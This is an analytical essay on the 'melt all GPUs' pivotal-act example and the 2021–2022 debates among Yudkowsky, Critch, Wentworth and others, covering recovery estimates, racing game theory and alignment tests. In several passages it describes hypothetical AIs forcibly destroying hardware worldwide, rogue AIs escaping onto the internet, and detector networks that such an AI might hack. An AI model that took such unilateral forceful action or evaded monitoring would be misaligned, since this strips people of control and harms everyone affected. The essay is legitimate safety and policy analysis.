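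Even a correct design would have to be built in factories. An engineer argued in 2022 that finding a solution had taken less than one percent of the effort on the hardware and software systems they had worked on, and that building and debugging had taken the rest. Standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took more than a year during it. Yudkowsky's shortest window for a pivotal act was three months, or about 13 weeks, so one order of parts could use up all of it. The objection is weaker against the route he described in 2008, which starts with made-to-order proteins rather than electronics, though a failed first attempt would still mean another round of laboratory work.

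AI has since become much better at designing proteins. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five different targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets.

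That success rate is very useful to a team that can test designs in a laboratory, but to almost no one else. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work on the first attempt is 0.11 to the tenth power, or about one in four billion. A team that can test each part separately needs only about nine designs per part, or about 90 in all. A self-copying machine would need far more than ten parts, and they would also have to work together. Proteins are also a favourable case, because AI can learn from the huge number of protein structures that laboratories have measured. No comparable collection of data exists for diamond-like machines.

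### Ordinary processors and disguised chips

Even if somebody built the machines, AI developers would still have central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose processors. One reader recalled research, some of it by the CPU maker Intel, in which CPUs had kept up with the GPUs of the time. Such results depend on *sparse* neural networks, in which most connections are zero and a CPU can skip them. In a later discussion, a defender of the GPU example pointed out that the most successful models are dense, and that nobody had found a good way to train large models sparsely from start to finish. The defender estimated that GPUs were about twenty times better than CPUs for this work.

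The machines could also destroy CPUs, but the economy runs on them. Destroying more kinds of computer would delay AGI for longer but do more damage to supply chains, hospitals and everything else that uses computers.

Chip designers would also react. They could study which chips the machines attacked, work out how the machines recognised a GPU, and design an AI chip that looked like something else. The reply in the November 2021 thread was that a project with such machines could also make further moves. That is probably true of an AI this capable, but making those moves would turn a single limited task into a contest with the world's engineers, in which the AI would have to keep deciding what else to destroy.

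The exception for single GPUs has also become harder to defend. *MegaTrain* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes training language models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on one GPU. Models of this size used to need many GPUs just to hold their parameters in memory.

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. One H100, a GPU that Nvidia announced in 2022, might do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so it would still need about 25 years. But if chips became ten times faster and algorithms ten times more efficient, training would take three months. A fixed limit of one GPU therefore gets weaker every year, and the machines would eventually have to measure computing power rather than count chips. They would also have to detect when thousands of people with one GPU each were training a model together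 over the internet.

### How much time it would buy

If the machines melted every GPU once and then stopped working, the delay would be short, because the chip factories would survive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, factories would have made half of the existing stock in the previous ten months, so they could replace all of it in about twenty months without expanding. As one reader remarked, the people responsible would probably be in prison by then, so they could not melt the new chips.

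A lasting ban would do more, but algorithms would keep improving. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a neural network to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. This figure, which came up in the 2021 debate, means that efficiency doubled about every 15.4 months.

Suppose the ban cuts the computing power available for AI a thousandfold. This is within the range given in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which puts advanced AI chips at tens to thousands of times the performance of consumer CPUs. A thousandfold cut is almost ten halvings, and each doubling of efficiency makes up for one halving. If efficiency doubles every 15.4 months, developers would make up the loss in about 13 years.

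Later estimates differ widely. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A halving time of eight months would reduce the 13 years to less than seven.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress for small models. Earlier estimates had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Under a GPU ban everyone would work at small scale,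 so the slower rate may be more relevant.

| Estimate | Efficiency doubles every | Time to make up a 20-fold cut | Time to make up a 1,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 15.4 months | 5.5 years | 12.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 2.9 years | 6.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at least 20 months | at least 7 years | at least 16.5 years |

These figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without GPUs, which is doubtful. Researchers find many improvements by trial and error, and with a twentieth of the computing power they could run only a twentieth as many experiments of the same size. The defender of the example expected progress to nearly stop. There may also be a minimum amount of computation that any algorithm would need. And few companies would pay for new chip factories if the machines destroyed the most profitable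 products.

Recovery could also be faster, because CPUs would improve too and the machines would leave research papers and stored copies of trained models untouched. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so a company could run a model like Claude slowly on CPUs and use it to look for better algorithms.

The table gives how long it would take to regain the level of AI that existed before the melting. If that level was still short of AGI, AGI would be delayed for longer. Even then, the delay would last only years or decades unless the machines also targeted whatever replaced GPUs. The defender thought this should be enough, and that a definition requiring safety for a billion years was too strict to be useful.

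### Who would control the machines afterwards

Another reader in November 2021 asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government to support the project. Without that support, the reader argued, the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as the GPUs melted, seize the AGI and use it for their own purposes.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do all this could probably make the machines melt other things without much more difficulty, or could credibly threaten to. But he admitted that he saw no realistic way for a project to get into that position, even if it had solved alignment. He did not expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or the governments of the countries they were in, to knowingly go along with any pivotal act. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, might set up an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He found either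 of these much easier to imagine than aligning the AI. He said the political problem looked far less impossible, but he didn't know how to solve it.

The reader doubted that an alliance with Singapore would be enough. Singapore would have helped destroy a great deal of other countries' property without their consent, and would come under tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure. Major powers would also be tempted to take the AGI and the team for themselves. The reply was that Singapore would be a much less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth.

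That answer undermines the example's original limit. Yudkowsky wrote in September that the machines would be used only to melt GPUs, and that restriction kept the task narrow. If the project's safety depends on being able to melt warships, its operators control the most powerful weapon in the world and must be willing to threaten people with it. Another reader concluded that any truly pivotal act would require the team to become a world government. States could avoid this by agreeing among themselves to inspect chip factories and data centres. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes such inspections.

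The reader also worried that people might solve alignment and still fail because nobody had worked on the politics. The reader had not realised that pivotal acts had a large political component, and suggested that Yudkowsky say so more often. He accepted that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything needed to keep the situation from collapsing immediately afterwards.

### Time pressure inside the project

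MIRI's 2017 strategy assumed that ending the danger from other projects would give humanity time to decide on its future. In 2024, Thomas Cederborg argued that even an AI that permanently shut down every rival might give humanity little time, because pressure to act quickly could also come from within the project that controlled the AI.

In one of his scenarios, the United Nations Security Council authorises a limited AI that shuts down all competing work and makes sure that any later AI pursues exactly the goal its designers give it. The world's voters will choose that goal, but for internal reasons they have to choose quickly, and one of the proposals has an unnoticed flaw. It would rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's vary by the same amount, then add them up. The resulting AI would give people long and pleasant lives while gently persuading them to shrink their populations,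 and humanity would die out within a few dozen generations. As a safeguard, the designers include a simulated judge who can veto the result, but the judge is too anxious to object to anything.

Cederborg assumes the deadline in this scenario. Possible causes include rival factions inside the project, or leaders who fear losing control of the AI before they can use it. The likelihood of such a deadline would depend on who ran the project and how much they trusted one another, which the GPU example leaves open. Under Arbital's definition, shutting down the rivals could still count as pivotal, because it would greatly improve humanity's chances. Cederborg concludes that people should start studying which goals are safe to give an AI before anyone carries out a pivotal act, since there may not be time afterwards.

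## The dispute over planning a unilateral act, April to June 2022

On 19 April 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a plan to melt the world's GPUs could do harm long before anyone has an AI able to carry it out. Dozens of people had told him that the first project to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. When he pressed those who talked about melting chip factories, some said they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen did, and thought that AI laboratories had a moral duty to do it.

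Critch counted as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking into rivals' computers, running automated media campaigns against them, threatening them, and releasing tiny robots to find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone. The last is essentially the "melt all GPUs" example, though he didn't call it that.

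### Harm from the intention alone

Critch asked readers to imagine hiring people for such a project. The staff would have to accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would notice and stop cooperating. As the team grew and people left for other employers, the feeling of "us against the world" would fade, and colleagues would start to suspect anyone with doubts of planning to betray the project. If the team did get a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

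The plan would also frighten rival companies, which would eventually learn of it as people changed jobs. They would fear for their property and safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. They would then try harder to get AGI first and take more risks to do so. In June Critch added that a chief executive should also fear employees with such plans, because someone willing to attack other companies for the greater good might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

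Critch gave no historical cases for these predictions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, counts against his prediction about a team's internal relations. It employed more than 100,000 people in great secrecy without collapsing, though it had government backing and took place during a war. Spies did pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which supports his prediction that rivals would find out.

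He also thought the usual argument for a pivotal act skipped a step. He agreed that if the world let all the later projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction, but he did not think it followed that the first project must destroy the others' hardware. He expected that a company would develop abilities that surprised people well before AGI. The company could demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

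Critch wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies like an AGI that has escaped onto the internet. But he opposed AGI companies planning to build such weapons.

One reader described a case in which this would come too late. A project builds an aligned AGI that very rapidly becomes superintelligent, and the AGI reports that a second project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. If the first project blows up Mars to convince the world that AI needs regulating, people will panic for the 20 hours they have left. The reader preferred to sabotage the second AI quietly. Critch's plan fails in this case, but the case depends on a fast local takeoff with no alarming demonstrations beforehand. If AI improves over several years in public view, outsiders have time to act.

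### Comparing the two routes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that listing the problems of a unilateral plan does not show that it is worse than the alternative, which is getting all the major governments to stop dangerous AI together. He said Critch would have to compare the two. Wentworth thought aiming for a unilateral act made success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after other players had reacted to the intention.

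Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from everything leading up to it. Critch argued that a project has to exist for years before it can act, and that it frightens other laboratories and institutions in the meantime. Wentworth said he had allowed for this, and that Critch had still not made the comparison.

Wentworth was right about the missing comparison, but he gave no calculation for his own estimate, which is extreme. Multiple orders of magnitude means at least a hundredfold. Even if the unilateral route were certain to work, the multilateral route would have at most a 1 percent chance of success, and it would have far less if the unilateral route is unlikely to work.

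A unilateral plan that is a hundred times more likely to work than a multilateral one could still be the worse choice, because a failed plan can affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the unilateral plan has a 5 percent chance of working and the multilateral plan 0.05 percent. If the multilateral plan fails, humanity still has a 20 percent chance of surviving for other reasons. If the unilateral plan fails, that chance is only 10 percent, because the plan causes fear and racing. The total chance of survival is then 14.5 percent under the unilateral plan and about 20 percent under the multilateral one. If the chance of surviving a failed multilateral plan were only 1 percent, fear and racing could lower it by at most one percentage point. The unilateral plan would then be better, with at least a 5 percent chance of survival compared with about 1 percent.

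The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely disaster is by default. A critic of pivotal acts made this point in June, saying that people who are almost sure of disaster favour acts that widen the range of possible outcomes, while slightly more hopeful people are much less keen on them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected this account of his view. He saw a pivotal act as a targeted solution to a specific problem rather than a last-resort gamble.

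### Gain-of-function research as a test case

Wentworth's evidence against regulation was *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists change microbes such as viruses in ways that can make them more contagious or deadly. The world had not banned it, even though regulators had plenty of ideas for controlling it and scientists had demonstrated frightening results. He expected AI to be harder to ban because its worst problems are harder to recognize than a plague, and because people stand to make fortunes from AI but not from dangerous viruses.

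The record is a little better than this suggests. The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, and has since issued an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which Wain-Hobson discusses in *Biosomething*. But these are one country's rules, and a pivotal act would have to match a worldwide ban.

Biological weapons are a more hopeful comparison. The Hoover Institution (2025) credits cultural and political norms with helping to halt their development and use, but warns that such norms need defending, since Russia, North Korea and Syria have recently used banned chemical weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. A norm that most states follow most of the time has been very valuable for biological weapons, but by Yudkowsky's argument, AI would need a norm that nobody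 breaks.

Critch's readers also argued about whether governments would take AI more seriously than viruses. One pointed out that an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states themselves, while dangerous viruses mainly threaten individuals. Another replied that COVID-19 had greatly strained the politics and economies of the United States and China. The reply supports Wentworth's argument, because even a pandemic that killed millions did not lead to a ban.

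Another reader suggested campaigning against gain-of-function research as practice for AI. Campaigners would learn what works, and their mistakes would do less harm. A clumsy first attempt to regulate AI might unite the industry against them, or tie AI safety to one political party and lead the other to oppose it.

Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned, which he said should be "vastly simpler" than developing hardware-destroying weapons for the whole of humanity. He called the larger proposal obviously impossible in real life, and promised to change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch succeeded. Critch conceded that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were watching from outside the universe, but from inside it he thought giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive. Critch's argument is a good reason to keep trying to persuade governments, but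 it doesn't show that persuasion is likely to succeed.

Wentworth later decided that events had counted somewhat against his view. He wrote that over the previous year the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping research into more capable AI, though there was still no ban and he did not expect one.

### Acting only if the chance arises

On the question of consent, one critic compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth instead imagined a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He said he would release it, because official approval and distribution would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime.

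Wentworth's version assumes that the virus works as claimed. In practice somebody has to judge whether it does, and people would reasonably object if only the team that made it did so. An AGI project faces the same problem, since Critch worried partly that the AI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers do not understand.

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a position between Critch's and Wentworth's. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should perhaps do so. If a team can build an AI that destroys every competing project, it has learned that dangerous AI has arrived, that other teams are probably close behind, and that regulation has not been strong enough to stop even this team.

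He did not expect such a norm to speed up the race. He reasoned that people who want to seize power will do so whatever the norm is, and that well-meaning teams should be equally happy for any other well-meaning team to get there first. Critch's point about intentions is a problem for this argument, because if the norm is public, every company knows that the winner is supposed to destroy its hardware and has much the same reason to be afraid as if the winner had planned the act itself. The companies would also have to agree on which teams mean well.

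Alexander was more worried that a team would act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He saw this as an ordinary weighing of risks, and asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be biased in weighing them. Critch had already given a reason in April, when he predicted that a team founded to save the world would want to "finally make a difference".

There is also a statistical reason, which Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*. If five teams have dangerous AIs and each independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking its AI for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. Even if no team is biased, the most optimistic team determines whether anyone acts.

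Other readers wanted to combine the two routes. A project would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to shut down dangerous research, and act alone only if they refused. The person who proposed this admitted that it could easily become a delayed unilateral plan, depending on how long the project would wait. Governments that knew about the fallback would also be negotiating under a threat, which Critch had listed as a form of force.

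### Many actors instead of one

Critch developed his alternative on 17 June in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published earlier that month, that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop everyone else from building AGI. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody must align a powerful AI and use it to stop them, while Critch concluded that no single person, institution or AI should try to do so alone. That same month, Paul Christiano rejected the need for a single decisive act.

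Critch thought humanity needs a *pivotal outcome* and could reach one through a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. One company might design the emitters, while states install them in their own territories. He thought such a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have reason to fear a sudden takeover. He did not predict that it would succeed, and he set aside whether the immune system would be enough.

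Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the weapons used against them. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" as his example "to be frank about these things being scary". This is a fair criticism of the immune system, which would need much the same worldwide power as a lasting ban on GPUs. But it also applies to Yudkowsky's own preferred act, which he has kept secret.

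An engineer in the discussion pointed out that non-nuclear pulse weapons probably still use explosives, so an emitter might amount to a missile with a small warhead. If the network was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it would have to fire into another nuclear power's territory. And if it checked ten million computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would attack ten computers by mistake every day.

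The engineer and another reader then discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the network. The engineer proposed that many separate machines inspect internet traffic and send alarms to a central computer in a fixed format, so that a hacked machine could send a false alarm but no harmful code. Each machine would also report many times a second that it was still running, and people would check every alarm before anyone fired. Good engineering can make the network much harder to break into. But the other reader objected that nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI, so the detection software would need frequent updates to keep up with the newest AIs, and an AI could attack the people who write those updates.

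Critch's proposal does have the advantage that states could start on parts of it before solving the rest. Making computers more secure is useful even if nobody builds an emitter, whereas a half-finished plan to melt GPUs achieves nothing and frightens people who hear about it.

### Copies of the best thinkers

Bensinger welcomed the search for pivotal processes but objected to ruling out pivotal acts. He suggested an act he liked better than melting GPUs, based on *whole-brain emulation*, the kind of brain simulation in Arbital's example of the fifty researchers. An AGI would develop the technology, and the project would run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before any became dangerous, without destroying property on a massive scale.

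Unlike Arbital's researchers, Bensinger's copies would also have to police the world. Their interventions would be more precise than melting every GPU, but they would still be a private group interfering in other countries' affairs. Few governments would accept that from people who think thousands of times faster than their own officials.

Readers also doubted that an AI built for the act would be much easier to align. An AI that understands brains well enough to copy them must be fairly general, and it would know a great deal about human minds, which Yudkowsky wanted a limited AI to avoid. One reader suggested that a limited AI could build scanning machines and test them on small pieces of living tissue, then on increasingly complex animals, and finally on people. Another said that a simulated person is the least that advanced AI could achieve, so developers would probably have AIs beyond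 human level before they could simulate anyone.

Bensinger's broader argument doesn't depend on brain emulation. He warned that plans with many steps and many actors can hide their weakest points, and that committees could slow down the most careful project until a careless one overtakes it. He also distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented faulty tests from harming people, but the resulting shortage of tests harmed far more. Similarly, refusing every pivotal act might avoid causing a disaster but fail to prevent one.

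Bensinger argued that even people who think a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary should not make it shameful to discuss one. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one, he reasoned, a taboo means giving up on survival in those cases. The critic he was arguing with put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 percent. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance, and offered to encourage people to take them seriously if his opponents would do the same for pivotal acts.

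The critic replied that talk of pivotal acts already crowds out gradual improvements. For example, a programme with an 80 percent chance of making a fifth of AI developers take safety seriously each year is by definition not pivotal. The critic also thought that the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Yudkowsky would answer that the programme still leaves some developers careless. If it won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about a tenth would still be careless after ten years, and he thinks one careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe.

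### When racing pays

Critch claimed that planning a pivotal act encourages racing. A forum user called yefreitor later examined this claim mathematically in a short post titled *Claim*, using a game in which two equally capable projects, A and B, each decide whether to race to build AGI.

Let *p* be the chance that building AGI causes a catastrophe, which gives each of the two projects a payoff of −1. If there is no catastrophe, the project that builds AGI first gets *w* and the other gets *r*, which is less than *w* but more than −1. If neither project races, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of building AGI first.

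In the first version of the game, the winner takes control of all other AI development, as it would after a successful pivotal act. The world runs the risk *p* only once, even if both sides race. In the second version the winner cannot stop the loser, so if both race, the world runs the risk twice and escapes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. A's expected payoffs are:

| Who races | Winner can stop the loser | Winner cannot stop the loser |
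|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − *p*)(*w* + *r*)/2 − *p* | (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>(*w* + *r*)/2 − [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>] |
| Only A | (1 − *p*)*w* − *p* | the same |
| Only B | (1 − *p*)*r* − *p* | the same |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, if B holds back, A gains by racing only if (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than *p*, which means *p* is below *w*/(1 + *w*).

The two cases differ when B races. If the winner can stop the loser, A gains (1 − *p*)(*w* − *r*)/2 by racing too. This amount is always positive, because holding back would give B the victory without making the world any safer. If the winner cannot stop the loser, holding back avoids a second risk to the world, so A gains by racing only if *p* is below (*w* − *r*)/(*w* + *r* + 2).

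Suppose that winning is worth 1 and a rival's success is worth 0.5. A then races against a project that holds back if the risk is below 50 percent. If the winner cannot stop the loser, A races against a racing project only if the risk is below about 14 percent. This gives the following stable outcomes, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone:

| Risk from each AGI | Winner can stop the loser | Winner cannot stop the loser |
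|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Both race; total risk 10 percent | Both race; total risk 19 percent |
| 30 percent | Both race; total risk 30 percent | One races; total risk 30 percent |
| 60 percent | Both race, with a total risk of 60 percent, or neither does | Neither races; no risk |

Yefreitor's warning is correct if each gamble carries a 60 percent risk, because the prospect of a pivotal act can then cause a race that would not otherwise happen. At 10 percent, a pivotal act nearly halves the total risk by preventing a second gamble. At 30 percent, the total risk is the same with or without a pivotal act if one of two equal rivals agrees to stand aside. If neither does, the risk without a pivotal act rises to 51 percent. Yefreitor did not discuss this middle range.

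Yudkowsky puts the risk from AGI far above 60 percent, so on his view the bottom row applies. But the projects act on their own estimates of the risk, and companies that are already racing presumably have much lower ones. One of Critch's readers made the related objection that companies already have so many reasons to race that somebody's plan for a pivotal act would hardly add to them.

With these payoffs, the first version is a *prisoner's dilemma* only when the risk is between about 43 and 50 percent. In that range, each project does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. The game at 60 percent is not a prisoner's dilemma, because above 50 percent a project that trusts its rival to hold back does best to hold back as well. Yefreitor, who had not checked the results carefully, wrongly concluded that such restraint could never survive the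 possibility of small mistakes. At a risk of 60 percent, A should hold back unless it thinks B is more than 67 percent likely to race, though at 51 percent that threshold falls to 14 percent.

These figures support Critch's emphasis on fear, because a plan to melt a rival's GPUs makes the rival both less trusting and more afraid of losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 expected any arms-control agreement to be very unstable because being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". In the game, this fear lowers *r*. If each side values the other's success at −0.5 instead of 0.5, both may race at any risk below 60 percent even when the winner cannot stop the loser, so hostility can drive a race even if nobody can carry out a pivotal act.

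A commitment to share the benefits would have the opposite effect. One of Critch's readers proposed a contract in which every developer agrees to stop if the first to build AGI asks it to, and to treat the others well if it is the first. The winner would need force only against those who refused to sign. If the contract raises the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk is 60 percent, A should hold back unless it thinks B is more than 91 percent likely to race. The contract would still need some way to make the winner keep its promise.

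The game also assumes that the two sides are equally capable. *pause from behind losing heroically* sets out conditions under which a project that cannot win is better off pausing, because it loses either way and pausing lowers the risk of an AI takeover. The leader may then be better off pausing too. Threatening to destroy the weaker project's hardware could, in that case, make a pause less likely by giving that project a reason to keep going.

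### What would settle the dispute

One reader suggested that the two routes are ends of a scale. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Every realistic plan needs some of both, and the less there is of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this framing.

Supporters of a unilateral act would have to name one and show that a project could align an AI well enough to carry it out. They would have to estimate its chance of success, accounting for years of suspicion, leaks and faster rivals, and show that humanity's chances without it are so poor that more racing could hardly worsen them. They would also need a way for people outside the project to check that the AI is safe before anyone uses it.

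Critch and his supporters would have to describe a process that specifies which states and companies would do each part and what would happen to those that refused. As another reader told him, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. They would also need evidence that demonstrations of dangerous AI lead governments to act, and that the process could reach the least careful developer before that developer builds an AGI.

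## "Burn all GPUs" as a test of alignment proposals, June 2022

On 5 June 2022, between Critch's two essays, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. MIRI reposted the list on its site five days later. In points 4 to 7, he argued that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act with a powerful aligned AI. He also asked anyone with an idea for aligning AI whether they could use that idea to align a system that can shut down all the world's GPUs.

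### Why waiting and weak AI are not enough

In point 4, Yudkowsky argued that simply deciding not to build AGI could not work, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Building a dangerous AI therefore takes less and less computing power, which puts it within reach of weaker and weaker actors. He estimated that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

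He treated such a halt as impossible to arrange rather than insufficient. As evidence, he said that some large AI laboratories had leaders who openly scorned all talk of AGI safety, and he named Facebook AI Research. This evidence concerned particular people in 2022, who could later change their minds or lose their jobs.

In point 5 he argued that building only AIs too weak to be dangerous is not enough. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. When people asked why developers couldn't use AI only for some safe-sounding job, as they often did, he answered that the job nearly always either takes more powerful thinking than it seems to or leaves every other project free to carry on.

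### A "mild overestimate"

Point 6 follows from these two. While only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for some very large task that stops the others. Yudkowsky's usual example was "burn all GPUs", which he called "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" required.

Yudkowsky said that destroying the GPUs is more than a pivotal act requires, though people often describe it as the smallest act that would be enough. If it were the minimal pivotal act, he explained, it would be the correct answer, and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it. He also repeated his 2021 objection that machines hunting for GPUs in the open would be needlessly hard to align.

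In 2024 or later, MIRI revised the list and replaced "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" of AI in points 6 and 7. The new term sounds less like a coup, but the argument, the GPU example and the remark about a mild overestimate are unchanged.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

Yudkowsky reported that many clever-sounding proposals fall apart when he asks how they would align a system able to shut down all GPUs. Either the proposed system couldn't do anything so powerful, or it could and would be no easier to align. How much such a failure shows depends on three levels of capability:

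- *r* is the level that the easiest sufficient act requires.
- *g* is the level that the GPU example requires.
- *c* is the highest level at which the proposed method keeps an AI aligned.

The example is an overestimate, so *g* is higher than *r*. A method fails the test if *c* is below *g*, but it is still strong enough for some sufficient act if *c* is at least *r*.

| Where the method stops working | Result of the test | Could it support a sufficient act? |
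|---|---|---|
| *c* below *r* | Fails | No |
| *c* between *r* and *g* | Fails | Yes |
| *c* at or above *g* | Passes | Yes |

The test therefore wrongly fails every method in the middle row. If destroying the GPUs would end the danger, the test never wrongly passes a method, because any method that passes can support at least that act.

Yudkowsky's denial that he recommends burning all GPUs is in tension with using the example as a test. If burning the GPUs took exactly as much power as the act he has in mind, the test would be exact, but he would then be recommending that somebody burn them. The more the example overstates the power needed, the more easily he can disown it, and the more usable alignment methods fail the test. He calls the overestimate "mild", which implies that the error is small, but he has never named the act he is comparing the example with, so nobody else can check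 how small.

An alignment method might have people approve each step of an AI's reasoning before it takes the next. On a capability scale from 0 to 100, a skilled human researcher might score 50 and the GPU example might require 90. If the method works only up to 70, where reviewers can no longer follow the steps, it fails the test. That is the right result if the easiest act sufficient to save the world requires 80. But if that act requires only 60, researchers who trusted the test would discard a method that could have worked.

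The size of the gap matters a great deal when there are many proposals. If their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, 90 out of every 100 fail. If *r* is 80, 10 of those 90 would have been good enough, or about 11 percent. If *r* is 60, 30 of the 90 would have been good enough, or a third.

A method that stops working below *r* may also have some value. An AI aligned up to 70 might help researchers find a method that works up to 75, and they could repeat this until they reached *r*. Yudkowsky would doubt that, because he considers alignment research a particularly dangerous subject for an AI to think about. The GPU test does not settle whether this process would work.

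A single scale of capability is a simplification. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also uses a single scale in *AI for AI safety* (2025). His "safety range", the range of capability that developers can handle safely, is close to *c*. A commenter on the piece objects that an AI's safety obviously depends on many things besides its capability.

Nanomachines that work inside a sealed factory might take almost as much skill to design as GPU-melting ones that work in the open air, yet be much easier to control. An alignment method could then be good enough for the factory nanomachines and fail for the GPU-melting ones, even if both tasks required the same capability. Yudkowsky therefore didn't need the overestimate to disown the example, since he could have preferred an equally demanding act that was easier to align.

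The test also assumes a particular kind of aligned AI. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that the GPU example relies on *corrigibility*, meaning roughly that an AI accepts its operators' orders and corrections. The review considers it more promising to have an AI learn what people value. Such an AI might refuse to destroy everyone's GPUs because it was aligned, so whether its operators could make it do so would be a poor test of its alignment.

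### Are there really no pivotal weak acts?

Point 7 rules out the easy way of making *r* small. A *pivotal weak act* would use an AI weak enough to be safe without being aligned, would stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and would be impossible for people without AI. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had named one because "nothing like that exists". Even Critch accepted this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

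Yudkowsky gave an argument, which has three steps:

1. People can't stop all dangerous AI projects today, because the people running those projects are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop.
2. An AI that changes this must therefore work out something that people could not have worked out themselves.
3. An AI able to do that is too powerful to be safe merely because it is weak.

The third step doesn't hold for AI in general. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and nobody had to align it first. The second step is also hasty, because an AI might help by doing familiar work on an enormous scale. Governments know how to inspect a data centre or look for faults in software, but they may not have enough skilled people to do it everywhere.

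To close these gaps, Yudkowsky relied on a failed search. He wrote in point 11 that pivotal weak acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find a weak act if one existed. If the chance that one exists was initially put at 30 percent, a failed search lowers it to about 4 percent if the searchers had a 90 percent chance of finding it, but only to about 26 percent if they had a 20 percent chance. Yudkowsky wrote in point 38 that the field of AI safety was not making real progress, so by his own account its failure to find a weak act is fairly weak evidence.

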